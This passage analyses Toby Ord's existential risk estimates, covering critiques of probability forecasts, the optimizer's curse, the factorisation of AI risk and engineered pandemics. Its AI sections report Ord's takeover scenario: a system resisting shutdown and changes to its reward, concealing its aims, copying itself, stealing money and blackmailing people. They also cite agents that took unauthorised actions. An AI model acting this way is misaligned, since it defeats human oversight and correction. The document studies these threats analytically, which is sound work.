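Ord printed numbers, even though they depend so much on where a person starts, because he thought a word like "serious" told readers too little. In the chapter that contains the table, he explains that some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean 1 in 4 and others take it to mean 1 in 50, and that the meaning also shifts with the stakes. People tend to use the phrase for things they can set aside, but even a small chance of an existential catastrophe may be too large to set aside. People also need numbers to compare risks that differ by many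 orders of magnitude, especially as the total depends mostly on a few large risks that are among the least well understood.

Some authors also avoid numbers because they don't want critics to hold them to a specific claim. Ord writes in a note to the book that he would "love to be pinned down", because others can improve on an estimate only if its author states it clearly.

*The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post written by an Alzheimer's researcher while reading the book, makes the opposite case, mainly on the grounds that a number suggests a certainty its author does not have and a method that does not exist. Genetics researchers distrust an association that rests on a few rare cases, even when they have large databases to check it against, and for existential risks there are no cases at all. The post cites the Cuban missile crisis, for which Ord puts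 the chance of nuclear war at between 10% and 50% without explaining how he reached that range. The researcher would have preferred Ord to describe the risk carefully in words and say which factors contributed most to his judgement.

The request for an explanation is fair, and it applies to several rows of the table. The complaint about false certainty is less convincing as a criticism of the table, because a credence of 1 in 10 allows that a better-informed person might say 1 in 1,000. As the example above shows, the credence may be an average that includes that possibility. But many readers won't know this and will mistake a printed figure for a measurement.

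### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has an adequate basis for estimates like Ord's for AI. They think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic: pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk from past cases in a reference class, such as drivers in the same city, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which class they choose. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any information about whether people will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control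 of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

A theory can replace past cases if it describes the process well. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids this way, and they can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no comparable theory of either. Even good data may not help much with estimating extremes. titotal took a pattern that researchers had found in the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended it to the whole human population, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. If the pattern dropped off very slightly faster beyond the data, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

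That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose judgement to trust. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown skill at predicting AI catastrophes, and people who overestimate rare events are very hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score, both common ways of scoring forecasts.

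The thought experiment is less damaging to a figure as high as Ord's 1 in 10. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of 44 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be only about 1%, so repeated overestimates of this size would soon show up. But nobody has 44 comparable events to test Ord on, so the problem of choosing a reference class returns.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a person with a wide range of estimates scores better by reporting the average than the middle of the range. This last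 criticism seems weak, because the average is also the right figure for deciding how much effort to devote to a risk, and Ord reports averages deliberately.

They object to governments using AI risk forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because the people who bear the burden are entitled to a reason they could accept. They do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. Their objection therefore applies to a minister citing Ord's estimate as grounds for a law, not to Ord publishing it.

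Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that numbers communicate better than words. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimist. The example could equally support Ord, since without the number nobody would have discovered how differently they and Khan used the word.

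One reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it were high. The objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor justify this difference in treatment by saying that those who want to limit people's freedom carry the burden of proof, but that principle is about political legitimacy and doesn't make a low probability any better supported than a high one.

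Another reader strengthened their case by pointing out that a policymaker needs to know what the risk would be without an action to judge how much the action would change it. For AI there may be no clear baseline of this kind, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Ord had the same difficulty when he tried to define business as usual.

### The optimizer's curse

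Even if nobody is biased, the largest figure in a ranking is likely to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. Someone overestimates A by a factor of eight and gets B almost right, so the list shows A at 2% and B at 1.1%. A is now at the top because of the error. Underestimated threats fall down the list, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out at the top.

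titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated how large this effect might be for existential risks. The simulation gives each of 100 imaginary threats a true probability, with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. These probabilities follow a power law, in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. It then multiplies each one by a random error, large enough that only about 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and picks out the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, the top threat had an estimate of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000 times.

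The result depends heavily on the settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate was about 1,000 times, and with 1,000 threats it was about a million. Each extra order of magnitude in the typical error multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. The curse also inflates estimates for speculative threats more than for well-studied ones. When half the threats had errors of two orders of magnitude and half had errors of one, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and titotal suggests that he could reasonably reverse that order after a correction if he thought the AI estimate was much more uncertain, though the post doesn't claim that he should.

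titotal is open about the limits of this work. The post had no peer review, its author claims no expertise in the subject, and nobody can check the model against real extinctions. The author chose a power law because it roughly fits many dangers, including earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, and considers it the likeliest place for the argument to fail. Those patterns compare small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the model has to compare different kinds of threat, such as asteroids and AI. The author also found combinations of settings for which the curse disappeared, and thinks the threats are worth preventing even if they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

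Commenters questioned these assumptions. One pointed out that the model almost excludes threats that really are very probable, and that nobody in it learns from evidence. With the original settings, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 10% or more is about 1 in 10,000. The model's assumptions therefore almost rule out a figure like Ord's for AI from the start.

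Another commenter thought that real threats differ by more than the model allowed, and that the results were too silly to believe. titotal reran the model with a wider spread of true risks and a typical error of one and a half orders of magnitude instead of two. The median overestimate fell but was still more than 100-fold. The same commenter noted that averages across many people contain less noise than individual estimates. titotal had already argued in the original post that even if discussion reduced a 50,000-fold error by a factor of 100, a 500-fold error would remain, and that people who talk to each other may share the same mistake.

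### How far to shrink an estimate

The usual remedy for the curse is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink less reliable estimates more. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, did something like this when it cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight, partly because the estimate relied on a single trial. titotal could not find a comparable adjustment in estimates of existential risk.

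Ord's estimates may not need a separate downward correction. If a person starts from a reasonable prior and weighs the evidence properly, the resulting credence already includes that correction, and applying it again would make the credence too low. But if Ord's prior was too high, or his figures are closer to first impressions than to carefully revised credences, they need to be reduced.

A worked example shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration, and neither Ord nor titotal uses these numbers. Suppose that before looking at a particular threat, a person expects true risks to centre on 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of *s* orders of magnitude. An estimator then gives a figure of 1 in 10, with a typical error of *e* orders of magnitude. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best guess moves from the prior towards the estimate by this fraction of the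 distance:

s² / (s² + e²)

The distance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 is four orders of magnitude. If *s* is 1 order of magnitude and *e* is 2, the fraction is 1/5, so the guess moves up by 0.8 orders of magnitude, to about 1 in 16,000. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the fraction is 4/5 and the guess moves up by 3.2, to about 1 in 63.

| Typical error of the estimate | True risks spread over 1 order of magnitude | True risks spread over 2 orders of magnitude |
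|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1 in 63 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

These are the middle values of the range that remains. Averaging over the range, as Ord does, would give higher figures. If true risks were spread over one order of magnitude, the average would be about 1 in 1,900 instead of the table's 1 in 16,000, and about 1 in 37 instead of its 1 in 63.

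The dispute is therefore about how large the errors are and how much true risks differ. In his caption, Ord allows for a factor of three either way, or about half an order of magnitude, while titotal assumes two orders of magnitude in the main simulation. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird found a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject, and thought that even the order of magnitude might remain uncertain after years of research. Ord also remarked that 1 in 100 is not so far from 1 in 10, which suggests a wider margin for AI than the one in his caption.

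Some evidence suggests that errors can be enormous. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked people from the same sample for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. At least one of those figures must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Ord had studied the subject for years and wrote his estimates as odds, so his errors are probably smaller than the respondents', but nobody knows by how much.

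The spread of true risks is no easier to establish. Scientists can estimate the spread for natural hazards from the record, but a new technology might belong to a different population of risks. Much of the disagreement between Ord and his critics is about whether it does.

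## Estimating the risk from unaligned AI

Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, 1 in 10, is the largest in the table. He explained it to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two estimates. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the next 100 years. If they do, he thinks humanity has about an 80% chance of keeping control of its future through the transition, which leaves a 20% chance of losing it.

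P(catastrophe from AI) = P(AI more intelligent than humanity) × P(humanity loses its potential, given such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord offered this as a broad overview of the problem. His first degree was in computer science and he had followed AI for a long time, so he may have used the two factors to summarise a judgement he had already formed. They still help anyone who disagrees with the 1 in 10 work out which factor they would change.

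### The chance that people build it

Ord said that 50% fitted what he knew about AI, and that surveys of AI experts and of the public had produced about the same figure. In the book he relied on an expert survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded.

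Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave its probability after 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

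A smaller group instead forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are logically similar, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. But this group's average forecast did not reach 50% until 2138, 122 years after the survey. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The researchers' seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to their forecasts.

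Ord knew the forecasts were shaky. A note in the book gives the later date from the jobs question and warns that the estimate may be unstable. In the book's pages on AI, reproduced in the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he also tells readers to treat the survey as a measure of what experts find plausible. He concludes from it that most experts don't think AI of this kind is impossible.

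The first factor is the chance of arrival by 2120, which neither date gives. We can convert the dates roughly by assuming that the chance is the same every year, though neither Ord nor Grace and colleagues make this calculation. A 50% chance by 2061 then becomes about 80% by 2120, and a 50% chance by 2138 becomes about 45%. With the second factor left at 20%, the AI row would be 16% on the first wording and 9% on the second. Ord's 50% is close to the lower of the two chances, and the choice of wording changes the row by less than a factor of two.

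### Why humans might lose control

The second factor depends on Ord's analogy with humanity's power over other species. He attributes that power to mental abilities, including the ability to communicate, learn and work in teams within and across generations. AI that surpassed people in almost every domain would take this advantage away.

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from the book published in Nautilus, Ord accepts that this might not be much cause for concern by itself, because people might hope to keep control in many ways, such as building systems that always obey commands or systems whose goals match their own. But he worries that nobody knows how to do either reliably.

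Ord uses reinforcement learning to explain why aligning AI is difficult. In this method, a reward function scores the results of an AI system's actions, and the system learns to act in ways that earn more reward. He thinks human values are too complex and subtle for designers to write into this function by hand. A system could try to infer them by watching people, but researchers are far from making this work fully, and people's values differ and change. Any near-term attempt would therefore leave out something important. This might do little harm in a weak system, but it would matter more as systems became better able to change the world. Some developers may also care less about human values in general than about winning wars or making a profit.

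If a system started to go wrong, people could try to switch it off. Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent system to resist, since it would get less reward once it was off. For the same reason, it would try to stop people from changing its reward function and would seek more money and computing power. Taking control from humanity would help with all of these aims. Because people would interfere, the system would have reason to hide what it was doing until they could no longer stop it.

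Sceptics sometimes reply that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that nobody wanted this. Ord agrees, but the system would still be pursuing its own goals, and researchers don't know how to build one that would respond by correcting those goals instead of working around the people who object.

Ord thinks an AI system could take over without robots, because dictators have gained control over large parts of the world by using words to get other people to fight for them. In his example, an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more computers, steals money through them, and then pays or blackmails people to help. Human criminals have already done each of these things. The last step, from the power of a criminal network to control of the world, is more speculative. The system might make itself more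 intelligent using the stolen computers, develop new weapons, or manipulate the leaders of powerful countries.

### Where the 20% comes from

This argument gives reasons to think that a loss of control is possible, but not a way to calculate its probability. Ord couldn't derive the 20% from data, because nobody has ever built anything more intelligent than humanity. He didn't go lower mainly because the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are "not that hopeful". He told Wiblin and colleagues that this makes it hard to be more than 80% confident of success.

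Alignment researchers' pessimism is some evidence that the risk is high, because they know better than anyone which approaches have failed. But people who expect alignment to be easy have little reason to spend their careers on it, so the field probably attracts pessimists.

The researchers in the 2016 survey were less worried than Ord. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, the median probability was 5% for an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome and 10% for one that was bad but not extremely so. Ord finds it remarkable that the typical researcher in a field would see a 1 in 20 chance of its ultimate goal turning out extremely badly. He follows the AI researchers on whether the technology will arrive, but his probability of catastrophe if it does is four times their median. If he had used their 5% as his second factor, the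 AI row would have been 2.5%.

This is defensible because few of these researchers worked on alignment, and the example of extinction may have led some of them to ignore futures in which people survive without any control. Nautilus reports that 70% of respondents to the same survey agreed with the broad argument of Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, for why advanced AI might be dangerous. But the expert community's views support only the first half of Ord's calculation.

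Koehler raised another doubt in the interview: a 20% chance of losing control of the future seemed a stronger claim given that almost nobody wants this and it could happen only through something people chose to build. Ord partly agreed, because if AI were certain to cause a catastrophe, people would hopefully refuse to turn it on. But he pointed out that governments built nuclear weapons even though they could lead to mutual destruction, and that some planners counted that risk as an advantage.

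Ord was more worried that the arguments would never be conclusive. Developers might estimate the danger differently, and those who thought it was small would go ahead. To use an example that is not Ord's, if ten groups could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it was safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 65%. Some developers might go ahead even if they believed the risk was real, because they expected to get most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger.

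Ord told his interviewers that a 2% risk would not be very different from his estimate of 10%, much as he says of 1 in 100 in the book. He said people should do much the same things in either case.

Ord is probably right that the risk should be taken seriously. He points out in a more recent interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Whether the risk is 10% or 2% matters more for deciding how to divide effort between risks. At 10%, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics in Ord's table, but at 2% it would be less dangerous.

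### What the row covers

The row includes futures in which people survive but have lost control. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI system that went badly wrong would not necessarily want to kill everyone. Humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to, so it might keep them alive to learn from them while it pursued its own goals.

In the book he also says that a takeover would leave people at the mercy of how a few designers had set up the system, but that with luck the outcome could be good or decent. This makes the 20% slightly ambiguous. In the interview he first described it as the chance that humanity does not stay in charge, but the 10% he derived from it covers only losses of control that turn out badly. The chance of losing control and the chance of losing it badly can be treated as the same only if good outcomes are rare enough to ignore.

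Aird found a larger ambiguity. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he lists five ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe:

- A system does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and perhaps seizes power.
- A system tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A system does what its operators want, but they are malicious or want power for themselves.
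- A system follows the values people think they have, and these differ from what they really value or ought to value.
- A system that is not an agent creates danger as a side effect, for instance by making nuclear deterrence less stable.

Ord concentrates on the first danger because he finds it the most plausible. But he also mentions developers who want to win wars, the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, and people gradually handing over more and more decisions to AI. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers all five dangers or only some of them and, if only some, whether Ord thinks the rest are negligible or never estimated them.

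On the last reading, Ord's 10% covers only the first danger, so the table could leave out a great deal of risk. Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four dangers may be substantial, and that none is more important than the other three combined. If he is right, the other three would add at least another 10 percentage points, and the total for AI would be around 20% or more. On the first reading, the total is 10% and the chance that an AI system seizes power is lower than that.

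Ord's calculation suggests a fairly broad reading of the row. His second factor is the chance that humanity loses its potential once something more intelligent exists, whether through a slow slide or a sudden takeover. The calculation seems to leave out the fifth danger when less advanced systems cause it, and if such a system helped to start a nuclear war, the catastrophe might belong in the nuclear row anyway. Misuse is harder to place. If a dictator used an obedient AI system to rule the world for ever, a human would still be in control, and Ord might count this under the dystopian scenarios in "other anthropogenic risks". Anyone comparing the row with another estimate needs to decide how to classify these cases first, especially if the other estimate covers only takeovers or only extinction.

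### Fodor's objections

In a 2020 critique of the book, James Fodor says he thinks the AI estimate is about 200 times too high. He doubts that AI researchers can forecast AI progress, because they study particular techniques rather than long-term technological change, and their field had made wildly optimistic predictions before. But he puts the chance of AI that outperforms people at essentially everything within the century at about 50%, the same as Ord. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about the second factor, which Fodor splits into three steps. The AI system must become able to take over, have a reason to do so, and either cause extinction or keep control permanently. He gives each step a 10% chance.

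0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Fodor disputes the first step, arguing that intelligence alone does not bring power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously because people learned to cooperate on a larger scale and to build on earlier achievements. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, Ord's examples, were good at taking over existing organisations and relied on loyalty and fear, but they were not the greatest minds of their time. Fodor thinks that an AI system without a body would struggle to inspire either loyalty or fear, and that its human helpers might turn on it.

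One commenter replied that the argument works equally well for whatever abilities do bring power. If dominating the world takes persuasion and organisation, future AI might become better than people at those too, and it could deal with people through a screen, as millions did during the pandemic. This seems a good reply to the claim that such a system could not gain power, but it gives weaker support to the claims that one would gain power quickly or could gain it while people were trying to stop it.

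On the second step, Fodor says that Ord assumes the system maximises a reward. People often settle for good enough or act from habit, and an AI system might do the same. Researchers might also create AI by simulating a human brain, and could then try to teach it values much as they would teach a child. One commenter accepted this criticism of Ord's argument but preferred Russell's argument that if researchers keep building systems that pursue fixed objectives, and those objectives are slightly wrong, more capable systems will pursue the wrong objectives more effectively. A second commenter thought this did not establish much, because the goals a system ends up with depend in a complicated way on how it is built and trained.

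Fodor's last objection is that an AI's control might not be permanent. A superintelligent system could change its own values, as people do, and might one day treat humans better. The commenter considered this possible but gave it less than a 1% chance, seeing no obvious reason for its values to change in humanity's favour.

The commenter's own estimate depended heavily on how the problem was divided into steps. Using Fodor's four steps, with an 80% chance that the AI is built and a 5% chance that a single system becomes able to take over, the commenter got about 1%. But the commenter thought it more likely that many AI systems would exist, and that a large share of them would want power and cooperate to get it. Treating motive and ability as one step with a 10% chance raised the estimate to about 8%, close to Ord's.

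Fodor's three steps would produce Ord's 20% if each had a probability of about 58% given the ones before it. Fodor gives each step 10%, which is easier to accept than the combined result of 1 in 1,000. That result implies being 99.9% sure that humanity would keep or regain control of its future after building something better than people at essentially everything. But Ord's single figure does not show which steps he thinks are likely. Fodor complains that Ord's figures can't be properly criticised without an account of how he reached them. The two-factor calculation partly answers this, but it leaves the 20% as unexplained as Ord's original 10% was.

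### Language models and agents

Ord's argument is about agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he would be "a lot less worried" if advanced AI turned out to be very unlike an agent and nobody was able or willing to turn it into one. A system that only answered questions would not be much like a rival species. But he thought that if it picked whichever answer it expected people to rate most highly, it would still be acting for the sake of consequences, and many of the same problems would remain.

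When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the most impressive steps towards general AI were systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to beat the best players at chess and Go. By February 2024, when he gave the talk published as *The Precipice Revisited*, the most impressive were language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and produce text. Ord observed that language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book "doesn't directly apply", which he called a big deal.

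He also saw that language models weaken another part of his argument. Game-playing systems had no information about human values, and it was unclear how anyone could supply it. Language models are trained on novels, textbooks and perhaps more academic ethics than Ord has read, so the difficulty is now to make them act on those values. Both changes would be reasons to lower the second factor. But Ord expected people to build powerful agents from language models, and he worried that competition between the world's largest companies would lead them to take more risks, though governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new probability.

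By 2026, developers had built many such agents, and companies had reported that some of their agents took actions nobody had authorised. These reports remove much of the comfort Ord could take in 2024 from the fact that language models are not agents by nature, since companies now routinely turn them into agents. But the reports don't establish that the second factor is 20%, or any other number. An agent that breaks its limits to finish a task may have no lasting aim of gaining power. Incidents that people notice can also make them more careful, and Ord's estimate already assumes that people will respond to some such warnings.

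Ord's views in the 2026 interview also include reasons for both optimism and concern. Wiblin reports that Ord thinks AI will probably not improve itself in a sudden explosion. In the gradual version he considers more likely, people stay involved and can correct mistakes. He also sees a great and unexpected advantage in current systems reasoning in human language, which researchers can read. But even a temporary acceleration could outpace safety research and remove the small failures people would otherwise learn from. A system that secretly had the wrong goals might also pass them on to the successors it helped design.

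### Newer forecasts for the first factor

Experts now expect advanced AI sooner than they did when Ord wrote the book. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, assuming that science continued without disruption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as it had been in 2016. A 13-year shift in a single year suggests that these forecasts react strongly to recent events.

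Ord's median for the arrival of "transformative AI" is now 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than 100 years away. If the interval leaves out 10% at each end, he must put the chance of arrival by 2120 between 50% and 90%.

The table below shows how the AI row changes if the first factor varies and the second stays at 20%. The figures for the surveys use the same rough conversion as before, which assumes a constant chance each year. Only the first row is Ord's calculation.

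| Basis for the first factor | Chance of arrival by 2120 | Multiplied by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ord in 2020 | 50% | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | 45% | 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | 80% | 16% |
| Stein-Perlman and colleagues, every task | 94% | 19% |
| Ord in 2026 | 50% to 90% | 10% to 18% |

The conversion probably makes the survey figures too high. Applied to Ord's median of 2038, it would give a more than 99% chance of arrival within 100 years, but his interval implies at least a 10% chance that arrival comes later or never. Forecasters who agree on the middle of the range can disagree a lot about how long arrival might take if it doesn't come early.

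Even so, raising the chance that AI arrives by 2120 to 80% seems reasonable, and would increase the row's estimate from 10% to 16%. Better forecasts of the arrival date can't raise it much further, since even certainty that AI would arrive by 2120 would only double Ord's original figure. Replacing his 20% for the second factor with the 5% from the 2016 survey would cut that figure to a quarter. The arrival date may still affect the second factor indirectly, since people with less time to prepare may be more likely to lose control.

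The forecasts also cover different kinds of AI. The surveys are about when machines could do every task, Ord's 2020 calculation concerns something more intelligent than humanity, and the book refers to agents that outperform people at almost every task. His 2026 definition requires AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. A system that meets this definition has already passed the first of Fodor's three steps, so the chance of losing control to it should be higher than for a system that is merely better than people at their jobs. Anyone who uses Ord's newer forecast for the first factor therefore also needs to reconsider the 20%.

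## Estimating the risk from engineered pandemics

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and only unaligned AI has a higher figure in his table. That is about 330 times his estimate for "naturally" arising pandemics, although people would fight both with much the same medicines and quarantines. When Koehler asked him why the two estimates differed so much, Ord said the main reason was intent.

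A natural pathogen kills only as a by-product of spreading, but someone designing a weapon may want to kill people. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's view that a person trying to wipe out humanity "is what makes the chance so much higher".

This is a good reason to estimate a higher risk from engineered pandemics than from natural ones, but it doesn't show whether the estimate should be 3, 300 or 30,000 times higher.

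### Laboratories, armies and small groups

Ord considers three kinds of engineered pandemic. One kind could start with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly so that they can recognise dangerous changes in the wild. For example, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier produced a strain of bird flu that could pass directly between mammals. Ord called this "a very bad move", partly because pathogens have escaped even from laboratories with the highest level of biosecurity, and Fouchier's laboratory was one level below that.

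The book lists several pathogen escapes. In 2004, SARS escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a British research facility and started an outbreak. The facility got its licence back after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. In 2014, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated polio virus into a Belgian river.

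Still, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't think much of the risk came from this research. The scientists make a disease somewhat worse than its wild relatives, but not thousands of times worse, so it would still be very difficult for an escaped strain to kill everyone.

State weapons programmes worry Ord more. The largest was the Soviet Union's, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and reportedly stockpiled over 20 tons of smallpox. Accidental releases of smallpox and anthrax killed civilians. Ord says in the book that there is no evidence of anyone trying to create a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but he thinks the logic of deterrence could lead a state to try. His example was a country like North Korea wanting a threat so terrible that nobody would invade it.

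Ord's other large worry is that biotechnology is becoming available to many more people. He pointed to two recent breakthroughs in genetic engineering that university students were repeating in science competitions within two years. Very few people want to kill everyone, but as more people become able to try, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one person in 100 million wanted to kill everyone, the chance of finding such a person would be about 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 skilled people and about 10% among 10 million. This calculation assumes that such people are as likely as anyone else to acquire the skills, which may be too pessimistic.

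Ord's example of a group with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult active between 1984 and 1995. It had several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists. It killed 22 people and injured thousands in chemical attacks, and it tried but failed to make an anthrax weapon.

Ord's 1 in 30 covers both states and small groups. Armies have far more resources, but they rarely have a reason to kill everybody, including their own side. A cult might want to, but would struggle to find the resources. Most of the risk must therefore come from a future in which a state builds a pathogen much worse than it needs, or in which building one becomes easy enough for a few people to do.

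### From the record to 1 in 30

The historical record gives a rough idea of how often pathogens escape and how often people try to turn them into weapons, but not of how likely any such event is to destroy humanity's potential, since none has come close. Suppose there will be ten serious attacks or escapes in the next hundred years. Each would need about a 1 in 300 chance of causing an existential catastrophe for the total to reach Ord's 1 in 30. If there were a hundred, each would need about a 1 in 3,000 chance. More research on past accidents might help someone choose between ten and a hundred, but it couldn't establish the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe.

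Ord gives no calculation in the book that leads to 1 in 30. For AI and nuclear war, he gave interviewers two factors that multiply to each estimate, but for engineered pandemics he gave only reasons to worry and a number. He says in the book that his estimates draw on more than the information and arguments in the chapters on each risk, because what he knows would not fit into a few pages. That may well be true, but it means readers can't check how he got from his reasons to 1 in 30.

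Ord addresses the objection that biological weapons have killed relatively few people so far. The death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks tend to follow a power law, so a short record will usually miss the worst events. This is a reason not to be reassured by the low death toll, but it doesn't by itself produce a figure as high as 1 in 30. titotal got a far lower figure for terrorism by extending the same kind of pattern.

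### Fodor's five steps

Fodor thinks Ord's estimate for AI is about 200 times too high, and he disagrees even more with Ord's estimate for pandemics. He breaks extinction by an engineered pathogen into five steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
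| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Someone produces and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

Ord's figure is about 17,000 times higher than Fodor's. Fodor says nobody should take his own numbers very seriously and he gives them mainly to show where he and Ord disagree.

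His lowest probability is for the first step, because killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. If a disease killed 90% of the world's population, nearly 800 million people would still be alive. Parts of the Americas lost up to 90% of their people after Europeans arrived, and civilisation there did not end. Fodor takes 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or indirectly. He doubts that famine would kill the survivors, since each of them would have more stored food.

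He also doubts that anyone would both want such a weapon and be able to develop it. A cult would have trouble testing one without the authorities noticing. The weapon would be a poor deterrent for a state, which could not prove it had one without revealing enough for other countries to prepare a defence. Ord emphasises that more people will be able to misuse biotechnology, but Fodor points out that more people will also be able to use it to prevent and cure disease, and that far more researchers work on that than on causing disease.

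One commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction directly through a pandemic would be extremely hard at present, and said most people in the field seemed to think so too. But the commenter found it odd to be so sure that no such pathogen could exist, since known diseases are products of evolution, which doesn't produce everything that is physically possible. Another commenter added that evolution was never "trying" to produce a pathogen that kills everyone. This is Ord's point about intent again, and it seems a strong objection to the 1%.

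The first commenter also thought Fodor was wrong to say that states would have no use for indiscriminate weapons, since the Soviet Union and others spent heavily on weapons meant to cause mass civilian deaths, whether or not this was rational. That answers Fodor's claim, but a weapon meant to devastate an enemy is very different from one that would kill everybody, and nobody has produced evidence that any state wanted a weapon of the second kind.

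Accepting the objection to the first step wouldn't bring Fodor close to Ord. If the first probability were 50% instead of 1%, his total would rise to 1 in 10,000. If the second were 50% as well, it would be 1 in 2,000. To get much higher, someone would also have to think that the world's defences were likely to fail together, for instance because a pandemic that overwhelmed governments would also stop scientists from developing a vaccine. If medicine were certain to fail whenever public health measures did, the total would be 1 in 200. (These variations are not Fodor's.)

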